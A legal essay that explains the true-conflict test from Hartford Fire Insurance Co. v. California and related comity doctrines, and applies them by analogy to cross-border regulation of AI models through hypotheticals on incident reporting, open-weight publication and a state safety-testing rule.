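# Hartford Fire's true-conflict test and AI models served worldwide

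## What Hartford Fire decided and why worldwide AI models raise the question again

In *Hartford Fire Insurance Co. v. California* (1993), the US Supreme Court considered how far US antitrust law reaches people who act abroad. A group of London reinsurers had asked the Court not to apply that law to them, out of respect for the British rules under which they did business. The Court refused by five votes to four because the reinsurers could have obeyed both countries' laws. They had therefore failed to show what the Court called a "true conflict", in which a person subject to two countries' laws cannot comply with both.

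The respect they appealed to is called comity. In *Hilton v. Guyot* (1895), the Supreme Court described comity as neither "absolute obligation" nor "mere courtesy and good will". Dodge (2015), in *International Comity in American Law*, counted more than 470 later quotations of that passage but still found the definition incomplete and ambiguous. Transnational Litigation Blog's *A Primer on International Comity* uses a plainer definition from the American Law Institute's latest summary of US foreign relations law: "deference to foreign states that is not required by international law."

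AI models raise the old problem on a larger scale, because a provider (the company that develops a model or offers it to users) can serve people in a hundred countries from one system. Each country may have rules about what the system can produce, what data went into it or what records the company keeps. When two countries' rules overlap, a court may have to decide whether it can decline to apply one of them. *Hartford Fire* is the obvious US precedent, but as of December 2026 no court appears to have applied it to a law that regulates AI. The holdings concern antitrust and a few other fields, such as bankruptcy, so any conclusion about AI is an argument by analogy.

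### The reinsurance case

Reinsurers insure insurance companies. In the 1980s, reinsurers that had covered the American liability market faced massive claims over asbestos and underground chemical pollution. Many of the underlying policies were occurrence-based, meaning they covered harm that happened during the policy's term, however late the claim came in. An insurer therefore could not determine its total losses for a year until long after the year had ended. A claims-made policy avoids this long delay because it covers only claims that arrive while it is in force.

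In 1988 the attorneys general of nineteen US states and a number of private plaintiffs sued in the federal court in San Francisco. They accused four large American insurers, several American reinsurers and brokers, and the London reinsurers of agreeing to replace occurrence-based cover with claims-made cover and to drop "sudden and accidental" pollution from liability policies. According to Lowenfeld (1995), in *Conflict, Balancing of Interests, and the Exercise of Jurisdiction to Prescribe*, the allegation that mattered for international law was that the London reinsurers had refused, in England, to reinsure American companies except on terms they had agreed among themselves. The plaintiffs argued that American insurers who could not get reinsurance stopped offering the cover, leaving their customers without it. They sued under the Sherman Act, the basic US antitrust statute, which outlaws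 agreements in restraint of trade among the states or "with foreign nations".

Lowenfeld was not neutral, since he had worked on the London defendants' brief to the Supreme Court. But he acknowledges in the editorial, against their interest, that they did not deny that their actions had direct and substantial effects in the United States. They argued that what they did was legal where they did it, and that they had complied fully with a system of regulation and self-regulation that Parliament had laid down.

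The British government filed a brief in their support, telling the Court that Parliament had set up "a comprehensive regulatory regime over the London reinsurance market" and that the alleged conduct was "perfectly consistent with British law and policy". Both quotations appear in a footnote to *Animal Sci. Prods. v. Hebei Welcome Pharma. Co. Ltd* (2021), a later judgment of the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York.

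Both lower courts accepted that American and English law conflicted, but they disagreed about how much the conflict mattered. Both applied the seven factors that the Ninth Circuit (the federal appeals court for the western states) had listed in *Timberlane Lumber Co. v. Bank of America* (1976). The district judge dismissed the case because no other factor outweighed the conflict with English policy. The Ninth Circuit found that every other factor favored applying US law and revived the case. Other appeals courts had split over whether judges should weigh such factors at all. *Throwback Thursday*, a retrospective on Transnational Litigation Blog by a former Supreme Court clerk who worked on the case, gives that split as the reason the Supreme Court took it.

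Justice David Souter, writing for the five-justice majority, said the only substantial question was whether a true conflict existed, and he found none. He did not settle the dispute about checklists. Justice Antonin Scalia and three colleagues dissented on the conflict question and would have let British interests prevail. The parties had settled by late 1994, so the London boycott remains an allegation.

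### How US law reached London in the first place

A court needs to consider comity only if its own country's law reaches the conduct. In *American Banana Co. v. United Fruit Co.* (1909), the Supreme Court largely limited the Sherman Act to conduct within the United States. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that judging people by rules other than those of the place where they acted would interfere with another sovereign's authority, "contrary to the comity of nations".

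The change came with a case about an aluminium cartel, *United States v. Aluminum Co. of America et al* (Hand, 1945), known as *Alcoa*. In 1931 a Canadian company that had taken over Alcoa's foreign properties joined French, German, Swiss and British producers in founding a corporation in Switzerland. The corporation at first gave each member a production quota. From 1936 it charged a royalty on whatever a member produced above its quota and divided the money among the members. Judge Learned Hand held the 1936 agreement unlawful, even though the producers had made it abroad, because they intended it to affect imports into the United States and it did. Hand wrote that a country may impose liability for conduct outside its borders that has consequences inside them, and that other countries "will ordinarily recognize" such liabilities.

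Under this effects test, a country's law may reach conduct abroad that was meant to have, and did have, substantial effects at home. Souter called the test well established by 1993, and the London reinsurers did not contest it. In 1982, Congress passed a statute that excludes foreign commerce other than imports from the Sherman Act unless the conduct has a "direct, substantial, and reasonably foreseeable effect" on US commerce.

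The test covers a wide range of foreign conduct. In their 2017 guidelines, the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission give the example of two companies with factories in the same foreign country that agree to charge more for a widget they sell around the world. The Sherman Act applies even if the American share of those sales is small and nobody mentioned America when making the deal. If the two companies sold access to AI models, the result should be the same, since a service open to the whole world will normally have American customers. The European Union and China also apply an effects approach in their competition law, according to Transnational Litigation Blog. American, European and Chinese regulators can therefore each claim jurisdiction over the same price agreement between AI companies, without showing that anything except the harm happened on their own territory.

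### When two laws truly conflict

In *Divined Comity*, Weingarten describes two ways a true conflict can arise under *Hartford Fire*. Either foreign law requires the defendant to do something US law forbids, or the defendant cannot comply with both countries' laws for some other reason. The Court did not need to say what might fall into the second category, but the reverse of the first seems a natural candidate, where US law requires something foreign law forbids. Courts had already seen this pattern in disputes over evidence, such as a 1958 case in which a US court ordered a Swiss company to produce documents in Switzerland, where handing them over might have been a crime.

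Conduct that foreign law merely permits is different, because people remain free to refrain from it. Each London reinsurer could have decided for itself what to offer American insurers, which would have satisfied the Sherman Act without breaking any British rule. Souter said that even a strong foreign policy to "permit or encourage" the conduct would not by itself prevent US antitrust law from applying. Refraining from conduct that a government encourages may be difficult or unwelcome, but it is still legal.

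This test also has a practical justification. Most of what one country forbids is lawful somewhere else. If a conflict existed whenever conduct was lawful abroad, the stricter country would have to consider giving way almost every time its law applied to a foreigner, and a company could improve its legal position by moving to the country with the loosest rules.

A bookkeeping example in the Restatement (Third), the American Law Institute's earlier summary of the field, shows how hard it is to establish a true conflict. Souter took the key sentence about complying with the laws of both states from the same work. In the example, one country requires a multinational company to keep its accounts on a cash basis, which records money when it moves. Another requires an accrual basis, which records income when the company earns it. Keeping two sets of books is a nuisance, but it lets the company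 obey both laws, so they do not conflict in the relevant sense. This is discouraging for a company that faces dozens of national AI laws, because duplicate paperwork, extra staff and separate audits for each country all look like the same kind of burden.

Lowenfeld, who had helped to write the Restatement, complained that Souter had misquoted it. The original passage says only that a subsection "does not apply" when a person can comply with both laws, whereas Souter wrote that "no conflict exists". The complaint seems fair, and the difference in wording matters. Lowenfeld imagined a British law that required reinsurers to submit their joint terms to a minister, who then approved them. Britain would have made a deliberate regulatory choice about those terms. But the reinsurers could have abandoned them without breaking British law, so on the majority's wording there would probably be no true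 conflict. Lowenfeld was not certain how Souter would have ruled.

The US government had offered the Court a slightly looser definition. Its brief proposed that a conflict exists where a foreign government directed the conduct, or where refraining from the conduct would have frustrated that government's clearly articulated policies. Transnational Litigation Blog describes Souter as adopting this definition. But the second part is hard to reconcile with his remark about policies that permit or encourage conduct, and later courts have used the narrower test of whether it is impossible to comply with both countries' laws.

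The Supreme Court did not decide what happens once a defendant shows a true conflict, because it found none in Hartford Fire. The Second Circuit faced that question in 2021, in a case about vitamin C. American buyers had sued four Chinese exporters for fixing prices, and after a jury trial the district court ordered the two companies that had not settled, an exporter and its parent, to pay about $148 million. The appeals court found a true conflict because the Chinese export rules, "taken at face value", required the exporters to coordinate their prices. It then weighed other factors, such as the nationality of the parties and the likely effect on foreign relations, and ordered the lower court to dismiss the case, with one judge dissenting. In the Second Circuit, a defendant who shows a true conflict can still lose when the court weighs these other factors.

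The *Throwback Thursday* post argues that this ruling misreads *Hartford Fire*. On its reading, *Hartford Fire* endorsed only foreign sovereign compulsion, a separate and narrower defence for people whom a foreign government forced to break US law under threat of serious sanctions.

### Two kinds of comity

Courts use the word "comity" for several things, and the true-conflict test belongs to only one of them, prescriptive comity. That phrase, which Scalia coined in his *Hartford Fire* dissent, means reading a statute so that it does not interfere unreasonably with another country's power to make law. Adjudicative comity is a court's choice to leave a case to a foreign court, typically because proceedings over the same dispute or the same bankruptcy are already under way there.

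The *Hartford Fire* majority blurred this distinction. Souter wrote as though the question were whether a court that has jurisdiction should decline to use it, which sounds like leaving the case to another court. But the reinsurers wanted the Court to say that the Sherman Act should not govern what they had done, not to send the case to London for trial. The Second Circuit now treats such arguments as questions about what the statute means, following the Supreme Court's approach in *F. Hoffmann-La Roche v. Empagran*, a 2004 case about a vitamin cartel.

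The label matters because, according to Weingarten, the Ninth Circuit requires a true conflict only in prescriptive cases and treats a conflict between the two laws as one consideration among several in adjudicative ones. If American users sued a French AI developer under a US statute, the developer might argue that the statute should not govern decisions it made in Paris under French law. It would then have to show a true conflict. If it argued instead that a French court was already hearing the same claim and should be left to finish, it might not need to show one.

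### Which way the test points

Comity of this sort is domestic law. Dodge explains that the United States decides for itself how much restraint to show under comity, whereas international law binds it from outside. *International Comity in the Restatement (Fourth) of Foreign Relations Law* (Dodge 2019) adds that nations are free to shape these doctrines. Hand had made a similar point in *Alcoa*: "as a court of the United States, we cannot look beyond our own law."

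The true-conflict test therefore determines only when a US court may decline to apply US law. It does not bind regulators or judges in Brussels, Beijing or London, who have their own doctrines of restraint or none, and it does not excuse an American company for breaking foreign law.

Suppose Congress forbade AI providers, wherever they were based, to keep records of conversations with American children, and a Chinese or French company served American users from computers at home. If the company's home law merely allowed it to keep such records, it could delete them and comply with both countries' laws, so there would be no true conflict and the US rule would apply. If its home law required it to keep every conversation for six months, including those with children abroad, the company could not obey both laws. It could then ask a US court not to apply the US rule. The court would still have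 to decide whether the true-conflict test, which comes from antitrust law, applies to a statute like this, and even if it does, the company might lose at the weighing stage.

A European statute already applies in the other direction. As Svantesson notes in *AI and Private International Law*, the European Union's AI Act covers providers who place AI systems or general-purpose models on the Union market "irrespective of whether those providers are established" there. This includes a Californian developer that offers its model in Germany. That developer cannot answer a European regulator by citing *Hartford Fire*. Arguing that US law allows what the AI Act forbids would not help. Even if US law required the forbidden conduct, the American test would not apply, because nobody in that proceeding is asking a US court to apply US law. Whether the Europeans should make allowances for such a conflict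 would be a question of European law.

A similar conflict has already arisen in antitrust. The Webb-Pomerene Act, a US statute, exempts certain associations of American exporters from US antitrust law, provided they do not harm competition at home. The Department of Justice warns in its guidelines that the exemption gives no immunity from foreign antitrust law, and cites a 1988 judgment in which the European Court of Justice refused to treat such an association as exempt from the European rules. The American exporters were then in roughly the same position as the London reinsurers five years later, facing objections from the place where the effects were felt to conduct their own government accepted.

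An American developer might still be able to use the test, but only in a US court and only against US law. If the AI Act required something that a US statute prohibited, the developer could ask the court not to apply the statute. Its position would be weaker than that of the vitamin C exporters, who acted in China under Chinese orders. Lowenfeld read *Hartford Fire* as preserving the rule that a mandatory law at the place of conduct prevails over the law at the place of effect, and a company that writes its software and runs its computers in California is, for most purposes, acting in the United States.

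### The parts of a served model

Where national rules could collide depends partly on what a provider runs. A model consists of its weights, a very large collection of numbers that determine how it behaves. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly to improve the model's output, and nobody writes them by hand. What the model has learned is spread across them. After training, the provider copies the weights to computers in one or more data centres and can use the same weights to serve people on every continent.

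The provider adds ordinary software around the weights. When someone in Lyon types a question, this software may first use the internet address or account details to estimate where the person is. It then puts written instructions, which the user normally does not see, in front of the question. These set the model's role and list subjects to avoid. A filter may block the question. If the question passes, the weights are used to produce an answer piece by piece, and a second filter may block or alter that answer before the user sees it. If someone in Ohio asks the same question at the same moment, the provider may apply different instructions and filters but usually uses the same weights.

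These outer layers make country-by-country compliance look feasible. A provider can write one set of instructions for France and another for the United States, or refuse to serve a country altogether (geoblocking). The layers serve the same purpose as the second set of books in the bookkeeping example. This assumes that the provider stays in control. With an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download and run, whoever runs the copy decides whether to keep any filters.

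Location is also harder to determine than it was in 1993, when everyone agreed that the reinsurers had acted in London and that the effects had occurred in America. Svantesson gives the example of an Italian company that develops an AI tool with the model and training data on servers in the United States and Singapore and with staff in India and Nigeria, and rejects the idea that the training has one location. More than two laws can also apply. Svantesson uses the term "hyper regulation" for cases where the laws that apply to a party are too complex for it to comply with, but there is a real risk that at least some of them will be enforced. The *Hartford Fire* test is of little help here because a court applying it compares what two laws require. A company that cannot keep up with fifty compatible laws has no conflict to show, unless a judge is willing to treat complexity alone as another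 way in which compliance is "otherwise impossible".

Svantesson doubts that AI adds much that is new here, since courts have struggled for years to locate online defamation and face the same search for connecting links. That seems right about location, but a model's weights are different. The London reinsurers were free to write one contract for an American client and another for a British one. An AI provider can similarly vary its instructions and filters, but a law about what data a company may train on, or what a model must be unable to do, applies to the weights themselves, which users in every country share.

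## The view that both countries' rules apply unless obeying both is impossible

There are four main views of what should happen when two countries' laws cover the same conduct. The strictest, which follows *Hartford Fire*, is that a company must obey both countries' laws, and a court should consider relief only if obeying one would mean breaking the other.

Suppose a US statute gives AI providers 72 hours to report a serious incident, while the law of a provider's home country allows 15 days. The provider learns on Monday morning that its model has given dangerous instructions to hospital staff. If it reports to the American regulator by Thursday morning and sends its own regulator a copy, it has probably met both deadlines. Its home law lets it wait but does not require it to, so comity does not arise.

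The two laws might differ in other ways. The American regulator might want only the basic facts, while the home regulator wants an explanation of the cause, which engineers may need two weeks to find. The provider then has to write two reports. If the countries define an incident differently or count the deadline from different moments, the provider also has to check each definition. All this costs money, but the provider can still comply with both laws. It could not do so if the home law forbade it to tell anyone about a fault until the home regulator had reviewed the fault, and the review took ten days.

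The provider might object that its home country chose 15 days for a reason, perhaps because legislators thought hurried reports were often wrong. On the strict view, that reason makes no difference, and the provider is in the same position as the London reinsurers.

### The case for the strict view

One advantage of the test is predictability, since a lawyer can often apply it by reading two statutes side by side. That is unusual in a field that *Comity as Conflict* (Childress, 2010) called "one of the most important, and yet least understood" in transnational cases. The seven factors, by contrast, had led two courts to opposite results in *Hartford Fire* itself.

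Scalia's dissent, which relied on a similar list of factors in the Restatement (Third), shows how much depends on the judge. The first factor covers both where an activity takes place and where its effects occur. According to Transnational Litigation Blog, Scalia quoted only the part about the activity, which favored Britain. From the second factor, he quoted the regulating country's ties to the defendant but left out its ties to the people the law protects. An AI provider planning to launch in thirty countries would struggle to predict which half of a factor a judge will emphasize.

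Dodge disputes the common assumption that comity must work through open-ended standards. The true-conflict test is a good example of a firmer rule, but it still leaves some uncertainty. The judges in the vitamin C case, for example, disagreed about what Chinese law required.

Supporters also argue that the strict view keeps judges out of foreign policy. The classic statement of this argument is *Laker Airways v. Sabena* (1984), decided nine years before *Hartford Fire* by the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Laker Airways, a British airline, had sued a group of American and European companies, mostly airlines, under US antitrust law. The British government responded by ordering businesses in Britain, apart from American airlines, not to comply with American antitrust measures in the matter. The court refused to weigh British interests against American ones. It objected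 that some of the proposed factors, such as how widely other countries accept the desirability of the regulation, were "purely political". A judge applying that factor to an AI statute might have to decide how much of the world agrees that the most capable models need a license. The court wrote, "Judges are not politicians", and thought diplomats were better placed to settle the matter.

But *Laker* goes further than *Hartford Fire*, because the D.C. Circuit accepted that the British and American laws were "contradictory and mutually inconsistent" and still let the American case go ahead. If judges cannot weigh national interests, it is hard to see how they should choose between two laws that truly conflict. According to Weingarten, the same court now first asks whether there is a true conflict and, if there is, considers further factors. The strict test therefore limits political weighing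 to a small number of cases but does not get rid of it.

Courts that refuse to weigh interests can also upset governments. In *Khulumani v. Barclay National Bank* (2007), victims of apartheid sued companies that had done business in South Africa. Weingarten notes that the Second Circuit declined to find a true conflict even though the US and South African governments had warned that the suit might deter investment there.

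The argument from respect for Congress is stronger. Trimble (1995), in *The Supreme Court and International Law*, praised Souter for deferring to the legislature and accused Scalia of wanting judges to restrain Congress with a rule that Congress had declined to adopt. Trimble observed that Congress had several times overturned decisions in which courts refused to apply US law abroad.

Transnational Litigation Blog describes one episode that fits the strict view well. In 1991 the Supreme Court held that Title VII, the main US statute on employment discrimination, did not cover discrimination abroad. Congress quickly extended the statute to American citizens working abroad for American companies or for foreign companies under American control. It excused employers if the law of the country where the employee worked required them to discriminate, but not if that law merely allowed it. Congress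 could put the same exception into an AI statute.

The record on antitrust is less clear. When Congress limited the Sherman Act's reach over foreign commerce in 1982, it neither adopted the weighing of interests nor ruled it out. According to the House report, the bill would have "no effect on the courts' ability to employ notions of comity".

Trimble thought Congress preferred broad statutes "tempered by executive discretion in enforcement". This works when the government decides whether to sue, because officials can drop a case that would damage relations with an ally. Private plaintiffs have no such reason to hold back, and under US antitrust law they can recover three times their losses. An AI statute that allowed users to sue would create the same problem. In a 2017 brief that Weingarten quotes, the US government told the Supreme Court that comity-based dismissals of private suits "should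 be rare" but that courts could order them in extraordinary circumstances.

The strict view also makes it harder for companies to choose the weakest regulator. In *Wood Pulp* (1988), producers in several countries had coordinated the prices they charged European customers. The European Court of Justice reasoned that if European competition law applied only where companies made their agreement, they would have "an easy means of evading" it. The American exporters relied on the Webb-Pomerene Act and argued that countries must act with moderation when they give a person contradictory orders. The court rejected their argument without deciding whether international law contains such a rule, because the Act did not require anyone to form an export cartel and so there was no contradiction.

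This reasoning applies easily to AI. If foreign courts treated one country's promise of light regulation as a reason not to apply their own law, developers based in that country would benefit from that promise in every market they served.

### Section 403 and the sentence Souter borrowed

Souter's wording came from comment e to section 403 of the Restatement (Third), which concerns a late stage of a longer analysis. Under section 402, the first stage, a country may regulate on the basis of territory, including effects there, or nationality. Section 403 adds that the regulation must not be unreasonable. Subsection (2) lists factors for judging this, including the importance of the regulation, another country's interest in regulating the same activity and the likelihood of conflict with that country's rules.

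A court reaches subsection (3) only if it is reasonable for both countries to regulate, both have done so, and their rules conflict. Each country must then weigh the other's interest and consider deferring to it. Comment e, which Souter misquoted, concerns only this weighing, which a court can skip if a person can comply with both laws.

Lowenfeld objected that Souter had turned a reason for skipping subsection (3) into a reason for skipping the whole analysis. In the reporting example, a court doing the full analysis under the Restatement (Third) would first consider whether it was reasonable for the United States to set a deadline for this foreign provider at all. The court would give weight to the home country's interest in regulating incidents even if both countries had the same aims, and more weight if their aims or methods differed. Lowenfeld compared these factors to "at least a yellow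 light". The American deadline would probably survive, especially for incidents that harmed Americans, but the court would have considered why the home country preferred 15 days.

Trimble replied, in effect, that the Restatement's meaning did not matter because section 403 did not describe what countries actually did and so was not international law. That reply gained support in 2018, when the American Law Institute dropped the balancing test from its next Restatement, having found that "state practice does not support a requirement of case-by-case balancing". Souter's misquotation is therefore a good reason not to cite the Restatement (Third) as authority for the strict rule, but the rule can still rest on the arguments about predictability, Congress and evasion.

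### The US government's wider definition

In its *Hartford Fire* brief, the US government took a position between Souter's and Scalia's. It supported the plaintiffs but, according to Transnational Litigation Blog, endorsed the Ninth Circuit's general approach of weighing factors. It also defined conflict more broadly than Souter did, to include frustrating a foreign government's clearly articulated policies.

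The government backed the other side, so it presumably did not think this wider definition helped the London reinsurers. One possible reason is that Britain's policy was to let the reinsurance market largely regulate itself. A reinsurer that kept offering occurrence-based cover would not have frustrated that policy.

The wider definition would matter most for AI where a government promotes a practice without requiring it. Suppose a country pays its laboratories to develop open-weight models, under a published policy of making its universities and small companies less dependent on foreign providers. The United States then forbids anyone to make the weights of the most capable models available to Americans. Because people anywhere can copy published weights, a laboratory could be sure of complying only if it kept its weights private. There is no conflict on the strict view, since the laboratory's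 home law does not require it to publish, but there probably is one on the US government's definition, because keeping the weights private would defeat the purpose of the funding. The laboratory could then ask the court to consider other factors, though it would not automatically win.

The result in the reporting example could also depend on the home legislature's purpose. If it chose 15 days only as a convenient limit, an earlier report to the Americans would not frustrate that purpose. But if it had declared that companies should finish investigating before they alert any regulator, the provider could at least argue that the two laws conflict.

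This definition would let defendants claim a conflict too easily. Governments publish many AI strategies, and a general commitment to innovation could support an objection to almost any restriction. A court would have to decide which policies really depended on the defendant's conduct, which is close to the political judgment that the strict view tries to avoid. A foreign government could also announce a policy after a lawsuit had started. Even Lowenfeld, who wanted courts to take a broad view of conflict, had long been skeptical of governments' claims in court to have a strong interest in a case.

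But the strict definition favors governments that give orders over governments that supervise. In a variant of his example about ministerial approval, Lowenfeld imagined agreements that take effect thirty days after filing unless the minister disapproves. Under an AI law that worked the same way, a developer might file a safety plan, which the regulator would study for a month and let stand. If US law forbade something in the plan, the regulator's review would not create a true conflict, but a one-line order to follow the plan would. A government that wants to shield its companies from US law therefore has a reason to order what it would otherwise only permit.

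### When compatible duties add up

Suppose 25 countries adopt the 72-hour rule, each with its own form, and each form takes eight hours of work by someone who understands the incident. A small provider has five such people, who can each work ten hours a day. That gives it 150 hours in three days, enough to complete 18 forms. The provider would miss seven deadlines, even though it could easily obey any two of the laws together.

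The provider could argue that complying with all 25 laws is "otherwise impossible". A defender of the strict view would reply that the problem is the provider's staffing, since a larger company could file all 25 reports and a small one could hire more people or prepare the forms in advance. If a shortage of staff counted as a conflict, the least prepared companies would get the most relief.

Setting aside one law would also be a poor remedy here. It resolves a contradiction between two laws, but a US court could set aside only the American duty, which would save the provider eight hours out of 200. The court would have no particular reason to think the United States should give way before the other 24 countries. If courts in all 25 countries set aside their own country's duty on the same reasoning, no regulator would receive a report.

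A court is badly placed to help, for the reasons these replies give, but the burden may still be intolerable. Trimble described the consequences of Souter's approach for multinational business as "not excessively harsh". That was a reasonable judgment about laws against price-fixing, because a company can comply with fifty such laws at once by not fixing prices. But duties to file reports, commission audits or keep records can add work with each new country. The more an AI law relies on such duties, the less the experience of antitrust should reassure providers.

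Defenders of the strict view can add that nobody has to serve 25 countries, although leaving some of them has drawbacks. They can also point out that governments can reduce the burden by agreeing on a common form or by accepting a report that a company has already filed elsewhere. Trimble wanted legislators and diplomats to work out differences of policy and cited a 1991 agreement between the United States and the European Commission on applying their competition laws. Until governments make similar arrangements for AI, compliance costs will fall most heavily on small providers, which have fewer customers to spread them across.

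## The view that courts should weigh both countries' interests

A court can ask whether applying its own country's law would be reasonable. The judge compares each country's connection with the dispute and what each has at stake. If the other country's claim is much stronger, the court declines to apply its own law, even if the defendant could have obeyed both countries' laws. US appeals courts developed this approach in the 1970s, the Restatement (Third) adopted a version of it in 1987, and four justices would have used it to decide *Hartford Fire*.

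### The lists of factors

In *Timberlane Lumber Co. v. Bank of America*, which the Ninth Circuit decided in 1976, an Oregon lumber business wanted to mill timber in Honduras and ship it to the United States. Timberlane alleged that Bank of America, which had a financial interest in two established Honduran mills, conspired with others to keep it out. It said that a front man for the conspirators acquired old debts secured on its mill and had Honduran courts attach its property, after which guards and troops shut the mill for a time. The trial judge dismissed the case, partly because he saw no "direct and substantial effect" on American foreign commerce.

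The appeals court revived it and said that the effects test was incomplete because it left out what other countries had at stake. Anything that affects American trade also affects some other country's trade, and may matter more there. The court therefore told judges to ask, after dealing with effects, whether US authority should cover the conduct "as a matter of international comity and fairness". They were to weigh seven things:

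- the degree of conflict with foreign law or policy
- the nationality of the parties and where they do business
- how far enforcement by either country is likely to achieve compliance
- how significant the effects in the United States are compared with those elsewhere
- any explicit purpose to harm or affect American commerce
- how foreseeable that effect was
- how important the conduct in the United States was compared with the conduct abroad

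The Ninth Circuit thought judges most needed to weigh both countries' interests in private lawsuits, because no government official has considered foreign relations before a private plaintiff sues. It also saw no sign that applying US law would conflict with Honduran law or policy. Under *Hartford Fire*, that would have ended the discussion of comity. In 1976 it was only one consideration, and the trial judge still had to compare the two countries' connections with the case. The Northern District of California did so in *Timberlane Lumber Co. v. Bank of America* (1983) and again dismissed the suit for lack of jurisdiction.

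In *Mannington Mills v. Congoleum* (1979), the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, expanded the list to ten factors. One company that made vinyl flooring in New Jersey had accused another of obtaining foreign patents by misleading foreign patent offices. Judge Joseph Weis's additions included whether the plaintiff had a remedy abroad, how the case might affect foreign relations, whether a treaty dealt with the issue, and whether Americans would accept a similar order from a foreign court. Childress and Silberman (2024) point out in *Prescriptive Comity* that another judge on the panel, Arlin Adams, took nearly the position that Souter took fourteen years later. Adams thought comity became significant only when foreign law required conduct inconsistent with the Sherman Act.

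Section 403(2) of the Restatement (Third) lists eight factors, many of them close to *Timberlane*'s. It adds the "justified expectations" that a regulation might protect or hurt, the regulation's importance to the international system, and its consistency with that system's traditions. Section 403 is also firmer than the judges had been, because it forbids unreasonable regulation outright.

### Scalia's dissent and Lowenfeld's criticism

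Scalia agreed with the majority that the Sherman Act could apply abroad and that the London agreements had substantial effects in the United States. But he treated the case as a question about what Congress meant. Courts presume that Congress stays within the limits international law places on a country's power to regulate foreigners, so they read a statute's general words as stopping there unless Congress says otherwise. Scalia used the factors in section 403(2) as a guide to those limits. The reinsurers were British companies, they had acted mainly in Britain, and Britain had a comprehensive scheme for regulating them. According to Childress and Silberman, he found it "unimaginable" that anyone would think it reasonable for the United States to regulate them too.

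Justice Scalia's best precedents came from shipping. In *Lauritzen v. Larsen* (1953), a Danish sailor who had joined a Danish ship in New York was injured in Havana and sued under the Jones Act, a US statute on injuries to seamen. The Supreme Court declined to apply the act because Denmark's connection to the case was so much stronger. It did so even though there was no true conflict in Souter's sense, since the shipowner could presumably have paid American damages without breaking Danish law. A defender of the majority could answer that ships are a special case, because maritime law has traditionally relied on the flag a ship flies and software has no equivalent.

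Lowenfeld's complaint about the misquoted Restatement was part of a larger disagreement with Souter. Lowenfeld explains in *Conflict, Balancing of Interests, and the Exercise of Jurisdiction to Prescribe* that the Restatement's drafters mostly avoided the word "comity" because it suggested discretion or even political judgment. They considered reasonableness a legal obligation, but Souter wrote of a court "declining" to exercise jurisdiction, which makes restraint sound optional. Lowenfeld was willing to drop the argument over words if people could agree on the content, but the difference could matter to a defendant. A judge who finds it unreasonable to apply a US law to a foreign AI developer can apply it anyway if restraint is optional, but if restraint is an obligation, doing so is an error of law that an appeals court can correct.

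### How the lower courts combined the two approaches

Souter left open what happens after a defendant shows a true conflict, and several appeals courts concluded that the old lists of factors still applied. In cases about how far a US statute reaches, the Second, Ninth and D.C. Circuits all apply the true-conflict test and then weigh the other factors, as in the vitamin C case.

The leading example is the Second Circuit's *Maxwell Communication Corp. ex rel. Homan v. Societe Generale* (1996). In 1991, the British media company controlled by Robert Maxwell entered insolvency proceedings in New York and London within a day of each other. Shortly before, it had repaid large sums to three European banks, including $30 million to Barclays. The company's administrators wanted to recover the money and share it among all the creditors. US law generally lets a bankrupt company recover certain payments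 it made to creditors in its last 90 days. English law also requires the company to have intended to put the creditor in a better position, a condition the administrators apparently could not have met.

The Second Circuit found a true conflict because no distribution of the company's assets could satisfy both rules. This was a generous reading of *Hartford Fire*, since English law did not require Barclays to return the $30 million but there is no suggestion that it forbade the bank to do so. The court explained that these rules work differently from antitrust law because they reallocate the money once a bankruptcy has begun rather than ban a payment. On that reasoning, two laws that divide the same money differently can conflict even if neither prohibits anything.

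At the second step, nearly every factor favoured England. About 80 percent of the company's assets were in the United States, but its managers and most of its creditors were British, and the banks had negotiated their loans in England. The two courts had also approved a joint plan for paying creditors, and the judges did not want to endanger that cooperation by "the selfish application of our law". They upheld the dismissal of the claims.

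Other cases show how much each step matters. Weingarten cites *In re Simon* (1998), in which the Ninth Circuit described comity as limited to cases with a true conflict. In *In re Sealed Case* (2019), Chinese banks refused to hand over records because Chinese law forbade it. As the Second Circuit later noted, the D.C. Circuit still upheld a contempt finding against them, because the records were essential to a national security investigation and the banks had not shown good faith. The vitamin C exporters, by contrast, won at the weighing stage.

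The two-step approach is much closer to Souter's position than to Scalia's, though it sounds like a compromise. Scalia wanted courts to weigh interests in cases where a defendant could obey both laws. Under the combined test, courts never weigh interests in those cases, however slight the defendant's connection with the United States. The factors were originally a reason to hold back US law in more cases, but now they mostly give courts a reason to apply it despite a true conflict.

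The Ninth Circuit's looser rule for adjudicative cases, which treats conflict as only one factor, comes from *Mujica v. AirScan* (2014). Colombian plaintiffs had sued two American companies over a bombing in Colombia, and the court did not read *Hartford Fire* as imposing "a rigid new set of requirements" in such a case. According to Weingarten, the legal scholar Maggie Gardner thinks the court was wrong to classify the case as adjudicative. If the boundary is that uncertain, a defendant that cannot show a true conflict has a strong reason to present its argument as one about respect for foreign courts.

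### A state safety rule and a distant developer

No court has weighed these factors in a dispute over AI safety rules, so this example is invented. Suppose Vermont forbids anyone to offer its residents a general-purpose AI model until an independent laboratory has spent 90 days testing whether the model helps people make biological weapons. A company in Seoul trains and tests its model there, under a Korean law that requires only an internal assessment. The model has six million users, of whom 600 live in Vermont.

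The company can obey both laws by launching in Vermont 90 days late, so there is no true conflict, and the two-step approach ends the analysis at that point. A judge who followed Scalia would continue, but would first have to decide whether his approach applies to a state's law, since most of the cases concern federal statutes and the US Constitution sets separate limits on what states can regulate beyond their borders.

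Several factors favour the company. It is Korean, has no staff or office in Vermont, and did all the work in Seoul. Korea has an obvious interest in how its own developers test their products. Only one user in 10,000 is in Vermont, so nearly all the model's effects occur elsewhere. Under the antitrust guidelines, the Sherman Act can apply even when the American share of sales is small, but that share is important in *Timberlane*'s comparison of effects. Vermont would also have difficulty collecting a fine from a company with no assets there. And if the positions were reversed, Americans would probably object to a Korean province holding up an American model for the sake of 600 people.

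Vermont also has good arguments. Its law protects people who live there. If the company bills subscriptions to Vermont addresses, it knows about those people and can hardly say that Vermont's regulation upset its justified expectations. Counting users may be the wrong way to measure the effects, because a single user with good enough instructions could kill thousands of people. None of the lists explains how a judge should treat a harm that is very unlikely but enormous. In an antitrust case, by contrast, buyers have usually already paid the higher prices, and economists can estimate the damage.

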